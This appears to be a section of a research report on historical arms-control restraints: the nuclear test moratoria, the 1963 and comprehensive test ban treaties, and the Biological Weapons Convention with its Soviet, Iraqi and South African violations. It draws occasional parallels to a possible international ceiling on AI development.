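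On the evening of 30 August, Washington time, the Soviet news agency broadcast the decision to resume testing, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. Five days later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, told Khrushchev that the news had been a blow to world opinion. According to the *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev replied that he had to demonstrate Soviet strength because the West had answered his plans for a German peace treaty with threats of war.

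The dispute over Berlin explains when the Soviet Union resumed testing. According to the intelligence estimate, new weapons from these tests could hardly be ready within a few months, so the tests' immediate use was to frighten people. But the Soviet Union had begun the tunnels more than a year before that summer's crisis, and the designers' backlog would probably have ended the halt before long even without the dispute.

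Some Americans suspected that the Soviet Union had tested underground during the moratorium. Khrushchev denied it to McCloy, and the list of tests that Russia published in the 1990s supports him. It shows no tests in 1959 or 1960 and the first underground test on 11 October 1961. If the list is accurate, the Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly, by announcing that it was resuming tests and then testing in the open air, and not through secret underground tests that nobody could reliably detect.

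### How many tests followed

The moratorium collapsed, and both superpowers then tested more often than before. The yearly counts below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
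| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All 59 Soviet tests of 1961 took place in the last four months of the year. One of them, on 30 October, was the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. Its official yield was 50 megatons, but Khalturin and colleagues prefer a figure of 58. Atmospheric tests on Novaya Zemlya released about 21 megatons before the moratorium and 219 in 1961 and 1962.

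The United States took two weeks to resume testing underground, on 15 September, but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962. By then a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had studied the Soviet tests and found, as Time reported, that the Soviet Union was catching up in many respects. Britain was reluctant to resume testing but did so in partnership with the United States. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found no strong lobbying for tests from the British military or atomic scientists.

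The three countries averaged 72 tests a year from 1958 to 1962, compared with 55 in 1957. On those figures, the halt postponed tests without preventing many. The comparison is rough because testing was growing quickly before the halt. At the 1958 rate, the three would have carried out 580 tests over the five years instead of 362, although the rush to beat the deadline had inflated the 1958 figure. Khrushchev's accumulated inventions are an early example of the kind of stockpile Kokotajlo fears from a failed AI agreement, though that one would consist of computing power.

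The experience also made a second informal halt less likely. In January 1963 President Kennedy delayed some underground tests in Nevada while negotiators talked, but he ruled out another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

### What the 1963 treaty banned

The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, whether for weapons or for civil purposes such as digging canals. It allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris leaves the territory of the country that sets them off. The treaty has no expiry date, though a member can withdraw on three months' notice. It does not provide for inspectors, so each government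 relies on its own instruments to detect violations.

McCloy had suggested much the same bargain to Khrushchev in July 1961, as a way to avoid a network of monitoring posts. Khrushchev did not accept it, and that September he complained to Nehru that the Americans wanted to keep testing underground. He had changed his mind by 1963, partly because Sakharov urged the Soviet leadership to accept.

Both sides had also concluded that underground tests would be enough for them. In 1957 the United States had set off a small device in a tunnel and found that the rock contained the radioactivity and the instruments still collected the data. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, Kennedy thought underground tests alone could sustain the American programme and saw no chance of ratifying a complete ban. The Soviet Union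 had carried out only two underground tests, but that was enough to persuade Moscow. It probably helped that the two countries had carried out 175 tests the year before the treaty and had fewer urgent ones waiting.

### Testing moves underground

The treaty's three original members carried out 591 tests of all kinds before 1964. From 1964 until they stopped testing in the early 1990s, they carried out 1,199 tests, about twice as many, all of them underground.

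The superpowers did give up their largest explosions when the 1963 ban moved their tests underground. Underground tests on Novaya Zemlya released about 26 megatons in 26 years, roughly a tenth of what atmospheric tests there had released in six years. Nobody has since exploded anything close in size to the giant Soviet bomb of 1961. But the superpowers could still test large warheads underground until 1976, when they began to observe a limit of 150 kilotons. A Soviet underground test of about 4.2 megatons in 1973 brought down more than 80 million cubic metres of mountainside.

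France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. China carried out all 23 of its atmospheric tests after the treaty, and France nearly all of its 50. Both were still developing their first weapons when the established powers had already conducted hundreds of tests. Khrushchev had warned McCloy in 1961 that newcomers would say they were entitled to the weapons others already had.

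### Breaches that both sides tolerated

The first known breach came after 15 months, on 15 January 1965, when a Soviet underground explosion in Kazakhstan vented radioactive material through the ground. Four days later the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that it had detected the release and that the State Department had asked Moscow for an explanation. Fallout reached Japan, according to Physics Today's *Limited Test Ban Treaty signed*. In 1970 an American test in Nevada opened a crack about 100 metres long and exposed 86 workers to radiation. Canadian authorities detected particles that had drifted over the border.

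Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) show that American officials privately listed Soviet "technical violations" while a gentlemen's agreement kept both governments from criticizing each other openly. Both had radioactive leaks from their own underground tests to explain, and both wanted to continue those tests.

A more serious breach may have occurred in 1979, when an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean near southern Africa. No government has officially called it a nuclear test, but the Arms Control Association considers the evidence strong that it was one, probably by Israel with South African help. Both countries had joined the treaty, so a test would have deliberately violated its central rule, yet the treaty again remained in force.

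### Did it last because it asked for so little?

A common explanation for the 1963 treaty's long life is that it banned only tests that its members could detect and could do without. The historical evidence is stronger for members being able to do without these tests than for their being able to detect them.

Detection clearly mattered in reaching a treaty, since the dispute over inspectors had blocked a complete ban for years. It is less clear that poor detection ended the moratorium, because the Soviet Union broke it openly and probably had not cheated before. Still, suspicion alone was strengthening the case for resuming tests. McCloy told Khrushchev that the Americans did not know whether Soviet scientists were testing in secret, and that they could not tolerate this uncertainty for long.

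The moratorium also left designers with nowhere to test, and their demands to resume testing grew each month. The treaty let them test underground. But that alternative was not enough to stop countries outside the treaty from testing in the atmosphere. France had tested underground since 1961 and China since 1969, yet both continued atmospheric tests for years, even though other countries could detect them.

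Politics also contributed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, but with only two restraints to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference it explains. The National Security Archive rates the treaty a success for public health, but says it made underground testing routine. The treaty protected people from fallout but did little to slow the development of new warheads.

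In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume nuclear testing. The United Nations was still warning against it in August 2026 (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). An underground test by either country would not break the 1963 treaty if the debris stayed within that country's borders.

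## The halt in nuclear explosions since the 1990s

Underground testing continued for more than three decades after the 1963 treaty. Between 1990 and 1996 the five established nuclear powers stopped one by one, and none of them has openly set off a nuclear explosion since. They negotiated a treaty to make the halt permanent, but it has never taken effect. The halt therefore depends largely on separate national promises, much like the 1958 moratorium, but it has lasted more than ten times as long.

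### The Soviet halt of 1985

The Soviet Union first tried stopping alone, under its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He began a moratorium on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and appealed to the United States to join. The Reagan administration refused. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*, the administration said it needed more tests to check its weapons and to develop the "Star Wars" missile defence. Some Western officials also doubted that the Soviet Union was giving up much. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* quoted a British newsletter on the view within NATO that Soviet designers had finished the tests for two new missiles before the halt began.

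Gorbachev extended the moratorium in August 1986, arguing that nobody can improve nuclear weapons without testing them (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*). If he was right, a one-sided halt left the Soviet Union a little further behind each month. Five senior officials raised this problem that December in a secret memorandum, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Zaykov, Sokolov, Dobrynin and colleagues, 1986). They counted 23 American tests since the halt began and warned that prolonging it might harm Soviet security. To keep the goodwill the halt had earned abroad, they proposed waiting for the first American explosion of 1987 and then testing about as often as before the halt.

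The Soviet Union resumed testing in late February 1987, after a halt of almost 19 months, but no surge like that of 1961 followed. It carried out 16 tests in about seven months, compared with 59 in the last four months of 1961.

### How the five powers stopped

Public opposition did more than diplomacy to end Soviet testing. In February 1989 the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a movement against the explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. Protests forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium and again invited the United States to join. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, extended it after the Soviet Union broke up.

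Congress took up the offer. On 2 October 1992 President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a law that banned American tests for nine months and set strict conditions on any later ones. The law banned all American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. The last American test had taken place nine days before he signed. Britain had tested in Nevada for decades and had no site of its own, so the American halt ended British testing too.

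In July 1993 President Clinton decided not to ask Congress for more nuclear tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* quotes his reasons. He thought more tests would make the weapons somewhat safer and more reliable, but that other countries would then resume testing, and that this harm would outweigh the benefits. He extended the moratorium and said he would prepare to resume if another country tested. China tested three months later. Its government told critics that it had carried out only 39 tests, against 1,054 by the United States, and needed a few more. The United States still did not resume, and China tested six more times before declaring a moratorium from 30 July 1996.

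President François Mitterrand suspended French nuclear testing on 8 April 1992, but his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more tests in June 1995. The French armed forces reportedly wanted to check existing warheads, validate a new one and develop a computer simulation that would make further tests unnecessary. Consumers around the world boycotted French goods. France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, then stopped.

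The French halt had lasted just under three years and five months. Chirac broke it as a step toward stopping permanently, and France backed a complete ban in August 1995, before the first of the new tests. A government that expects a permanent ban has a reason to test while it still can, as all three powers did in 1958.

The table gives each country's last known test. The Congressional Research Service takes its totals for the five powers from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The other totals count the explosions each government announced.

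| Country | Tests | Last test | Full years since, at December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | October 1990 | 36 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | 35 |
| United States | 1,030 | 23 September 1992 | 34 |
| France | 210 | 27 January 1996 | 30 |
| China | 45 | 29 July 1996 | 30 |
| India | 6 | 13 May 1998 | 28 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 30 May 1998 | 28 |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | 9 |

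### A treaty that has not taken effect

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in Geneva in January 1994. The United States proposed that the treaty last only ten years, but dropped the idea in January 1995. The established nuclear powers wanted to continue very small tests, and China wanted to allow explosions for civil purposes. By mid-1996 they had given up both exceptions. India and Iran then blocked agreement in Geneva, where decisions required consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996.

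The CTBT prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small, and has no end date. The five powers understand this to rule out any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes, on average, at least one more to split. They can still conduct subcritical experiments, which use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting such a reaction.

The treaty provides for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations to detect violations. They record ground tremors and sound waves in the ocean and the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Most already operate. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, says the network can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). If the treaty were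 in force, its members could also send inspectors to a suspicious site at short notice.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can take effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. These are the countries that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The negotiators wanted to make sure that no country capable of building a bomb could stay outside while the treaty bound its rivals, but the rule also gave each of the 44 a veto. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty, but it still lacked ratification by nine of the 44, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). They are the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt.

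The US Senate rejected the CTBT on 13 October 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Approval required a two-thirds majority. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused for two years to take up the treaty, while Democrats demanded hearings. At the end of September the Republican leaders suddenly offered a vote within days. One of the treaty's leading opponents later said that 34 senators, enough to defeat it, had already agreed to vote against it. The Democrats accepted a slightly later date and then found they were far short of the votes they needed. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a handful of opponents insisted on going ahead.

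Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that Russian authorities blame the United States for keeping the treaty out of force. Russia remains a signatory, and signatories are legally bound not to defeat a treaty's purpose, even before it takes effect. The five powers acknowledged in September 2016 that a nuclear test would defeat this treaty's purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). So the halt has some legal basis, but no inspectors and no formal procedure for dealing with violations.

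### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India announced five nuclear explosions on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan replied with six at the end of the month. Both then declared moratoria. In 2009 a former Indian official said that the country's hydrogen bomb had fallen short of its intended yield, and called for more tests. Other Indian officials disputed the claim, and India has kept to its moratorium. Pakistan says it will not be the first in the region to resume testing. North Korea tested six times between October 2006 and September 2017, and the monitoring network detected all six.

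None of the three had signed the CTBT, so it is debatable whether they breached anything. India had said in 1996 that it would not sign. But other governments still expected it not to test, and the United States imposed sanctions on both India and Pakistan. If India's tests count, the first breach came less than 20 months after the treaty opened for signature. If only tests by signatories count, there has been no confirmed breach in 30 years.

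The longer figure is more informative for public health and the arms race between the great powers. It is less useful for an AI ceiling, because a single country that never signed the agreement might be able to cause the harm the ceiling is meant to prevent.

### Why the halt has lasted

By the start of December 2026, the five powers had gone 30 years and four months without an acknowledged nuclear test. That is slightly longer than the START treaties lasted, according to AI 2040, though those treaties took effect and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not.

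After the Cold War the need for improved warheads fell, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and designers gradually found ways to maintain existing warheads without test explosions. American laboratories take warheads apart to check for ageing and model explosions on supercomputers. They check the models against experiments and records of past explosions. Between 1997 and August 2014 they carried out 28 subcritical experiments in Nevada. By 2016 the government was spending about $8.8 billion a year on nuclear weapons work, much of it on maintaining the arsenal without tests. Panels of the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 and 2012 that the United States did not need test explosions to keep its existing weapons reliable.

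The United States stopped testing five years before its first subcritical experiment, and Clinton extended the moratorium when simulation methods were largely unproven, so simulation does not explain how the halt began. It does help explain why the weapons laboratories never built up the kind of pressure Khrushchev described in 1961, because they kept their staff, their budgets and much of their work. Simulation has limits, however. In 2007 the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, said the government could not guarantee the moratorium, because it might one day find a fault in a warhead that it could not diagnose or repair without a test.

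The better a substitute for the restricted activity works, the more it also weakens the restraint. Under an AI ceiling, the closest equivalent might be using small models to research better training methods. Allowing this research would probably make the ceiling easier for AI companies to accept, but it would also let them build more capable systems as soon as the ceiling ended.

Better detection has helped too, mainly by keeping false alarms from growing into disputes. In August 1997 instruments recorded a tremor near the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, and early reports suggested a nuclear test. The US government later concluded that it was an earthquake under the Arctic Ocean, 130 kilometres from the site. In 1959 a tremor like that could have started a dispute that nobody could settle. The Academy's 2002 panel also judged that a rival could not make significant progress with tests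 too small to detect, which made the remaining uncertainty less worrying. But detection did not stop the three countries that tested after 1996, all of which announced their tests.

Another explanation is that the countries with the most test data gain the most from a halt. The United States has records from 1,030 explosions and China from 45, and China cannot close the gap while nobody tests. Experts interviewed for Defense News in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. This explains American restraint well, but it also implies that China and India should be impatient to resume. They probably hold back because of the response they expect. A Chinese test would give the United States an excuse to resume as well, and American designers have far more experience and money.

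Russia said in 2005 that it would observe the moratorium as long as the other nuclear powers did, and Clinton had taken much the same position in 1993. Promises that depend on one another can hold for decades, because no country wants to be the first to test, and then fail within months. Even so, the United States and Russia did not resume testing in response to China's tests of 1993 to 1996 or those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, though a test by either the United States or Russia would be much harder for the others to ignore.

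The lack of a treaty in force may even have made the halt easier to maintain, because a president who would never have accepted a permanent ban could accept a moratorium he was free to end. George W. Bush's administration opposed the CTBT and wanted to shorten the two to three years it would need to prepare a test, but it never conducted one.

### Accusations and threats since 2025

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, not the Department of War, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosions and others thought he meant missile flights, and later statements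 by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant.

Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. Opponents of the CTBT had for years suspected the two countries of very small tests. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The American government said that China had hidden the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, according to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna. During the first moratorium, American scientists had worried that tests could be muffled this way.

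The public evidence cannot confirm or refute the charge. Floyd (2026) said that the monitoring network recorded two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart, both well below the size at which it can identify a nuclear explosion. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported that the country's ambassador in Vienna cited an earlier statement by Floyd in rejecting the accusation. Inspectors might have been able to find out, but they have no right to visit until the treaty takes effect. If China did test, the first breach by a signatory came after almost 24 years, and the halt continued through the more than five years before the United States made its detailed accusation.

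Governments have discussed ways to settle such disputes without the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments. In October 2026 the United States and China were reportedly discussing visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026).

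Lederer reported that the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August 2026 that any resumption of nuclear testing could lead other countries to test in return and start an arms race. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in September that the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, but that he believed it was still exploring its options. At the end of that month the NNSA (2026) set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of small nuclear tests. On 20 November Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, was still urging the United States to resume nuclear testing, partly to learn how well modern technology would withstand a nuclear attack (Bolt, 2026, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing*). By early December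 no country had announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's in September 2017.

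## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. A laboratory that develops these weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, and the weapons give no signal like the tremor from a nuclear explosion, which instruments can record on the other side of the world. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 member countries. None has ever withdrawn. But the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official keepers, was violating it when it took effect and was still violating it when the country dissolved in 1991.

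### From Nixon's decision to a treaty

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of biological weapons in war. Countries could still develop and stockpile them, and many that joined reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The United States had signed but not ratified the protocol, and had run a biological weapons programme since the Second World War.

President Nixon ended that programme on 25 November 1969. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he gave up lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and said their effects were unpredictable and might be impossible to control. The formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian), confined future work to defence and required the Pentagon to plan the disposal of existing stocks. It allowed research into offensive methods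 where defenders needed to know what they might face. Nixon did not make any of this conditional on what other countries did.

Nixon probably did not think he was giving up much by renouncing biological weapons. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Some of the scientists who had pressed for the decision argued that biological weapons would mainly help poorer countries, which could not afford nuclear ones. If they were right, the United States would gain from a ban that bound everyone.

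Nixon therefore backed a draft treaty Britain had proposed that summer, which until then only Canada had supported. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty covering chemical weapons as well, and the talks made no progress through 1970. In March 1971 the Soviet side agreed to a treaty limited to biological weapons and toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. By August the two superpowers had submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, after 22 governments, including those of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, had ratified it.

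### What the convention forbids

Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or help anyone else do so. They had nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy any they had or convert them to peaceful use. Members may keep germs in types and amounts that they can justify for medicine, protection or other peaceful purposes, so the same work may be legal or illegal depending on its purpose.

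The convention has no end date. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must say what those events are. Finke recommends a similar withdrawal clause for an agreement limiting AI, with four months' notice.

A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Soviet Union could veto any Council investigation, as Russia can now. No member requested one until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running illegal laboratories in Ukraine. The Council voted down the request.

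Western governments had argued with the Soviet Union for years over inspectors for a nuclear test ban, but they gave way on inspections much more easily when negotiating a ban on biological weapons. They doubted that inspectors could verify such a ban, and the United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons with or without a treaty.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that Soviet leaders decided to build a large new programme around the time Nixon was closing the American one. They planned to use the new genetic engineering methods that Berg and other Western scientists were soon debating in public. Soviet biology had fallen behind under Stalin, when the state suppressed genetics, and senior scientists told the leadership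 that military funding would let it catch up.

Soviet officials also seem to have thought that Nixon was lying. Ken Alibek, who later became deputy head of the main Soviet weapons organisation, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the announcement and assumed that the Americans had just hidden their programme better. The United States had stopped, but without inspections it could not prove this convincingly.

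Biopreparat, the organisation Alibek joined, was officially a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Historians usually date its founding to 1973 or 1974, after the Soviet Union signed the convention but before it took effect. At its height, the Soviet programme included five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The institutes and factories worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

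In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals that foreigners needed permission to visit. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news got out. That October, a small émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported an accident. American analysts then looked again at satellite pictures from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound. The Soviet government said people had eaten tainted meat and accused Washington of inventing a scandal to justify an arms race.

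Tainted meat was a plausible cover story because anthrax was common among livestock in the region. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to assess the evidence, and he doubted that there had been an accident at the compound. He had another reason to distrust the intelligence agencies: the Reagan administration had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and he and other investigators had found the charge unsupported. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present the tainted-meat explanation in the United States, and the following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

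Meselson finally led a team to the city in 1992 and again in 1993. The team mapped where the victims had been, compared this with wind records, and found that nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. In 1994 he published the conclusion that the anthrax had come from there. He still thought the release might have been small enough to come from defensive research, which the convention allows, though American weapons experts rejected this. It took 15 years to settle where the anthrax had come from, and even then people could disagree about whether work at the site had broken the treaty.

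### The defectors and the cover-up

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, who defected to Britain in late October 1989. Britain shared his account with the United States. President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev in Malta about five weeks after the defection and did not mention the subject. Bush was dealing with German reunification and Gorbachev's weakening position, and a public quarrel over biological weapons could have complicated both.

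Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal. They argued over how to respond, according to documents made public in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict years of statements that the country had never had such weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the suggestion the next day.

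On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow jointly and privately protested against the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Politburo member in charge of military industry wrote to Gorbachev about the protest the next day, and Hoffman considers the letter so selective that it misled Gorbachev. A few days later the US secretary of state, James Baker, gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the programme. Shevardnadze promised to look into it. In August he assured Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons, reading from notes that officials had drafted.

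The Soviet Union let British and American experts visit some of the sites in January 1991. The experts left more suspicious than they had arrived, but their hosts kept denying everything.

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, ended the official denials. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he privately told Bush that the American accusations were true. In April he ordered Russia to comply with the convention. On 27 May he repeated the admission in a newspaper interview and said that some of his own experts had tried to keep the truth from him. "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush," he said. Alibek left for the United States that October, after Russia had admitted the programme.

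Yeltsin's interview came 17 years and two months after the convention took effect, and just over 20 years after the Soviet Union signed it in 1972. British and American officials had known about most of the programme since Pasechnik's defection, so it stayed hidden from them for about 14 and a half years after the convention took effect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, concludes that the convention itself failed to detect the violation. This is unsurprising, because its members had not given anyone the job of looking for violations.

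Nobody knows for certain when the breach ended. Outsiders have never inspected Russia's main military laboratories, and in 1998 a senior Russian general again denied that the army had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. *Russia Biological Overview*, from the Washington nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, still describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the programme Russia dismantled. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia maintains an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

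### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but had not ratified it when it began a serious weapons programme in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iran. By the 1991 Gulf War it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, though it did not use them. The ceasefire terms led Iraq to ratify the convention and to admit UN inspectors with far wider powers than inspectors had under any earlier arms-control treaty.

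Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. In July 1995, after inspectors confronted it with purchases it could not explain, it admitted producing the agents. It admitted loading them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August. The inspectors took a long time given their powers, but they got the first admission without a defector.

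South Africa ratified the convention in 1975 and started a secret programme, Project Coast, in 1981. An army doctor ran it through front companies, and the government described it as defensive. It was small, and its scientists worked partly on ways to kill individual opponents of apartheid. The government ended it in the early 1990s. The public heard the details in 1998, when several of the scientists testified to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses.

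| Country | Joined the convention | Known offensive work after signing | Publicly established | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 1975 | From the convention's first day to at least 1992 | 1992 | 17 years |
| South Africa | 1975 | 1981 to early 1990s | 1998 | About 17 years |
| Iraq | Signed 1972, ratified 1991 | Mid-1980s to 1991 | 1995 | About 10 years |

The table can include only programmes that came to light, and all three did so around the time of a lost war or the end of a regime. It would omit any programme that a surviving government has kept secret.

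### The failed inspection protocol

The revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq persuaded members to try adding inspections. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, allowed random visits to some of them, and let members request investigations of suspected violations.

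The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said that it would not catch a determined cheat, but would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefence research. Wasil and colleagues mention only the concern for proprietary information, which was serious for the country with the world's largest biotechnology industry. The defence secrets mattered too. That September, the *New York Times* revealed several classified American projects that some arms-control experts thought came close to breaking the convention.

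The American argument about cheats was partly right. The experts who toured Soviet sites in 1991 saw a good deal but could prove very little, because their hosts could describe almost any building as a vaccine plant. The visits made them more suspicious, though, and in Iraq, inspectors who pursued similar suspicions for years obtained an admission. Inspections under the protocol would have been much weaker than those in Iraq, but they might still have made a programme of 50 institutes harder to hide.

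On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. Delegates could not agree on a final declaration and suspended the meeting for a year. An account for the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, described the conference as close to collapse.

### The talks in late 2026

Members did not take up verification again in earnest until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group can decide only by consensus. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), most delegations broadly support the group's draft report, but Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions. The United States has also raised difficulties, including over whether verification measures should be legally binding.

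CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, by the end of the ninth session on 21 August 2026. They were further from success than that figure suggests, because they had accepted each paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the whole report. If they do not, none of them has to stand by what they agreed. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies controls on transfers as one of the hardest remaining disputes. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports.

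The tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message that day, UN secretary-general António Guterres said the convention had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years, but AI and biotechnology were now making biological weapons easier to obtain (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" if the group failed.

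Even if the negotiations succeed, they would not bring inspections. The draft would create one body to advise on new science and another to promote cooperation between members. The August negotiations on verification were about which subjects later discussions might cover. A review conference in 2027 has to consider the group's report, and the next review conference is due in 2032.

### Whether the ban worked

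Biological weapons have not spread widely, although commentators have expected them to for half a century. CBW Events gives the convention a large share of the credit. No member is known to have used these weapons in war since the convention took effect, though South Africa's scientists supplied poisons for murders. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army defence laboratory, where work with anthrax was legal.

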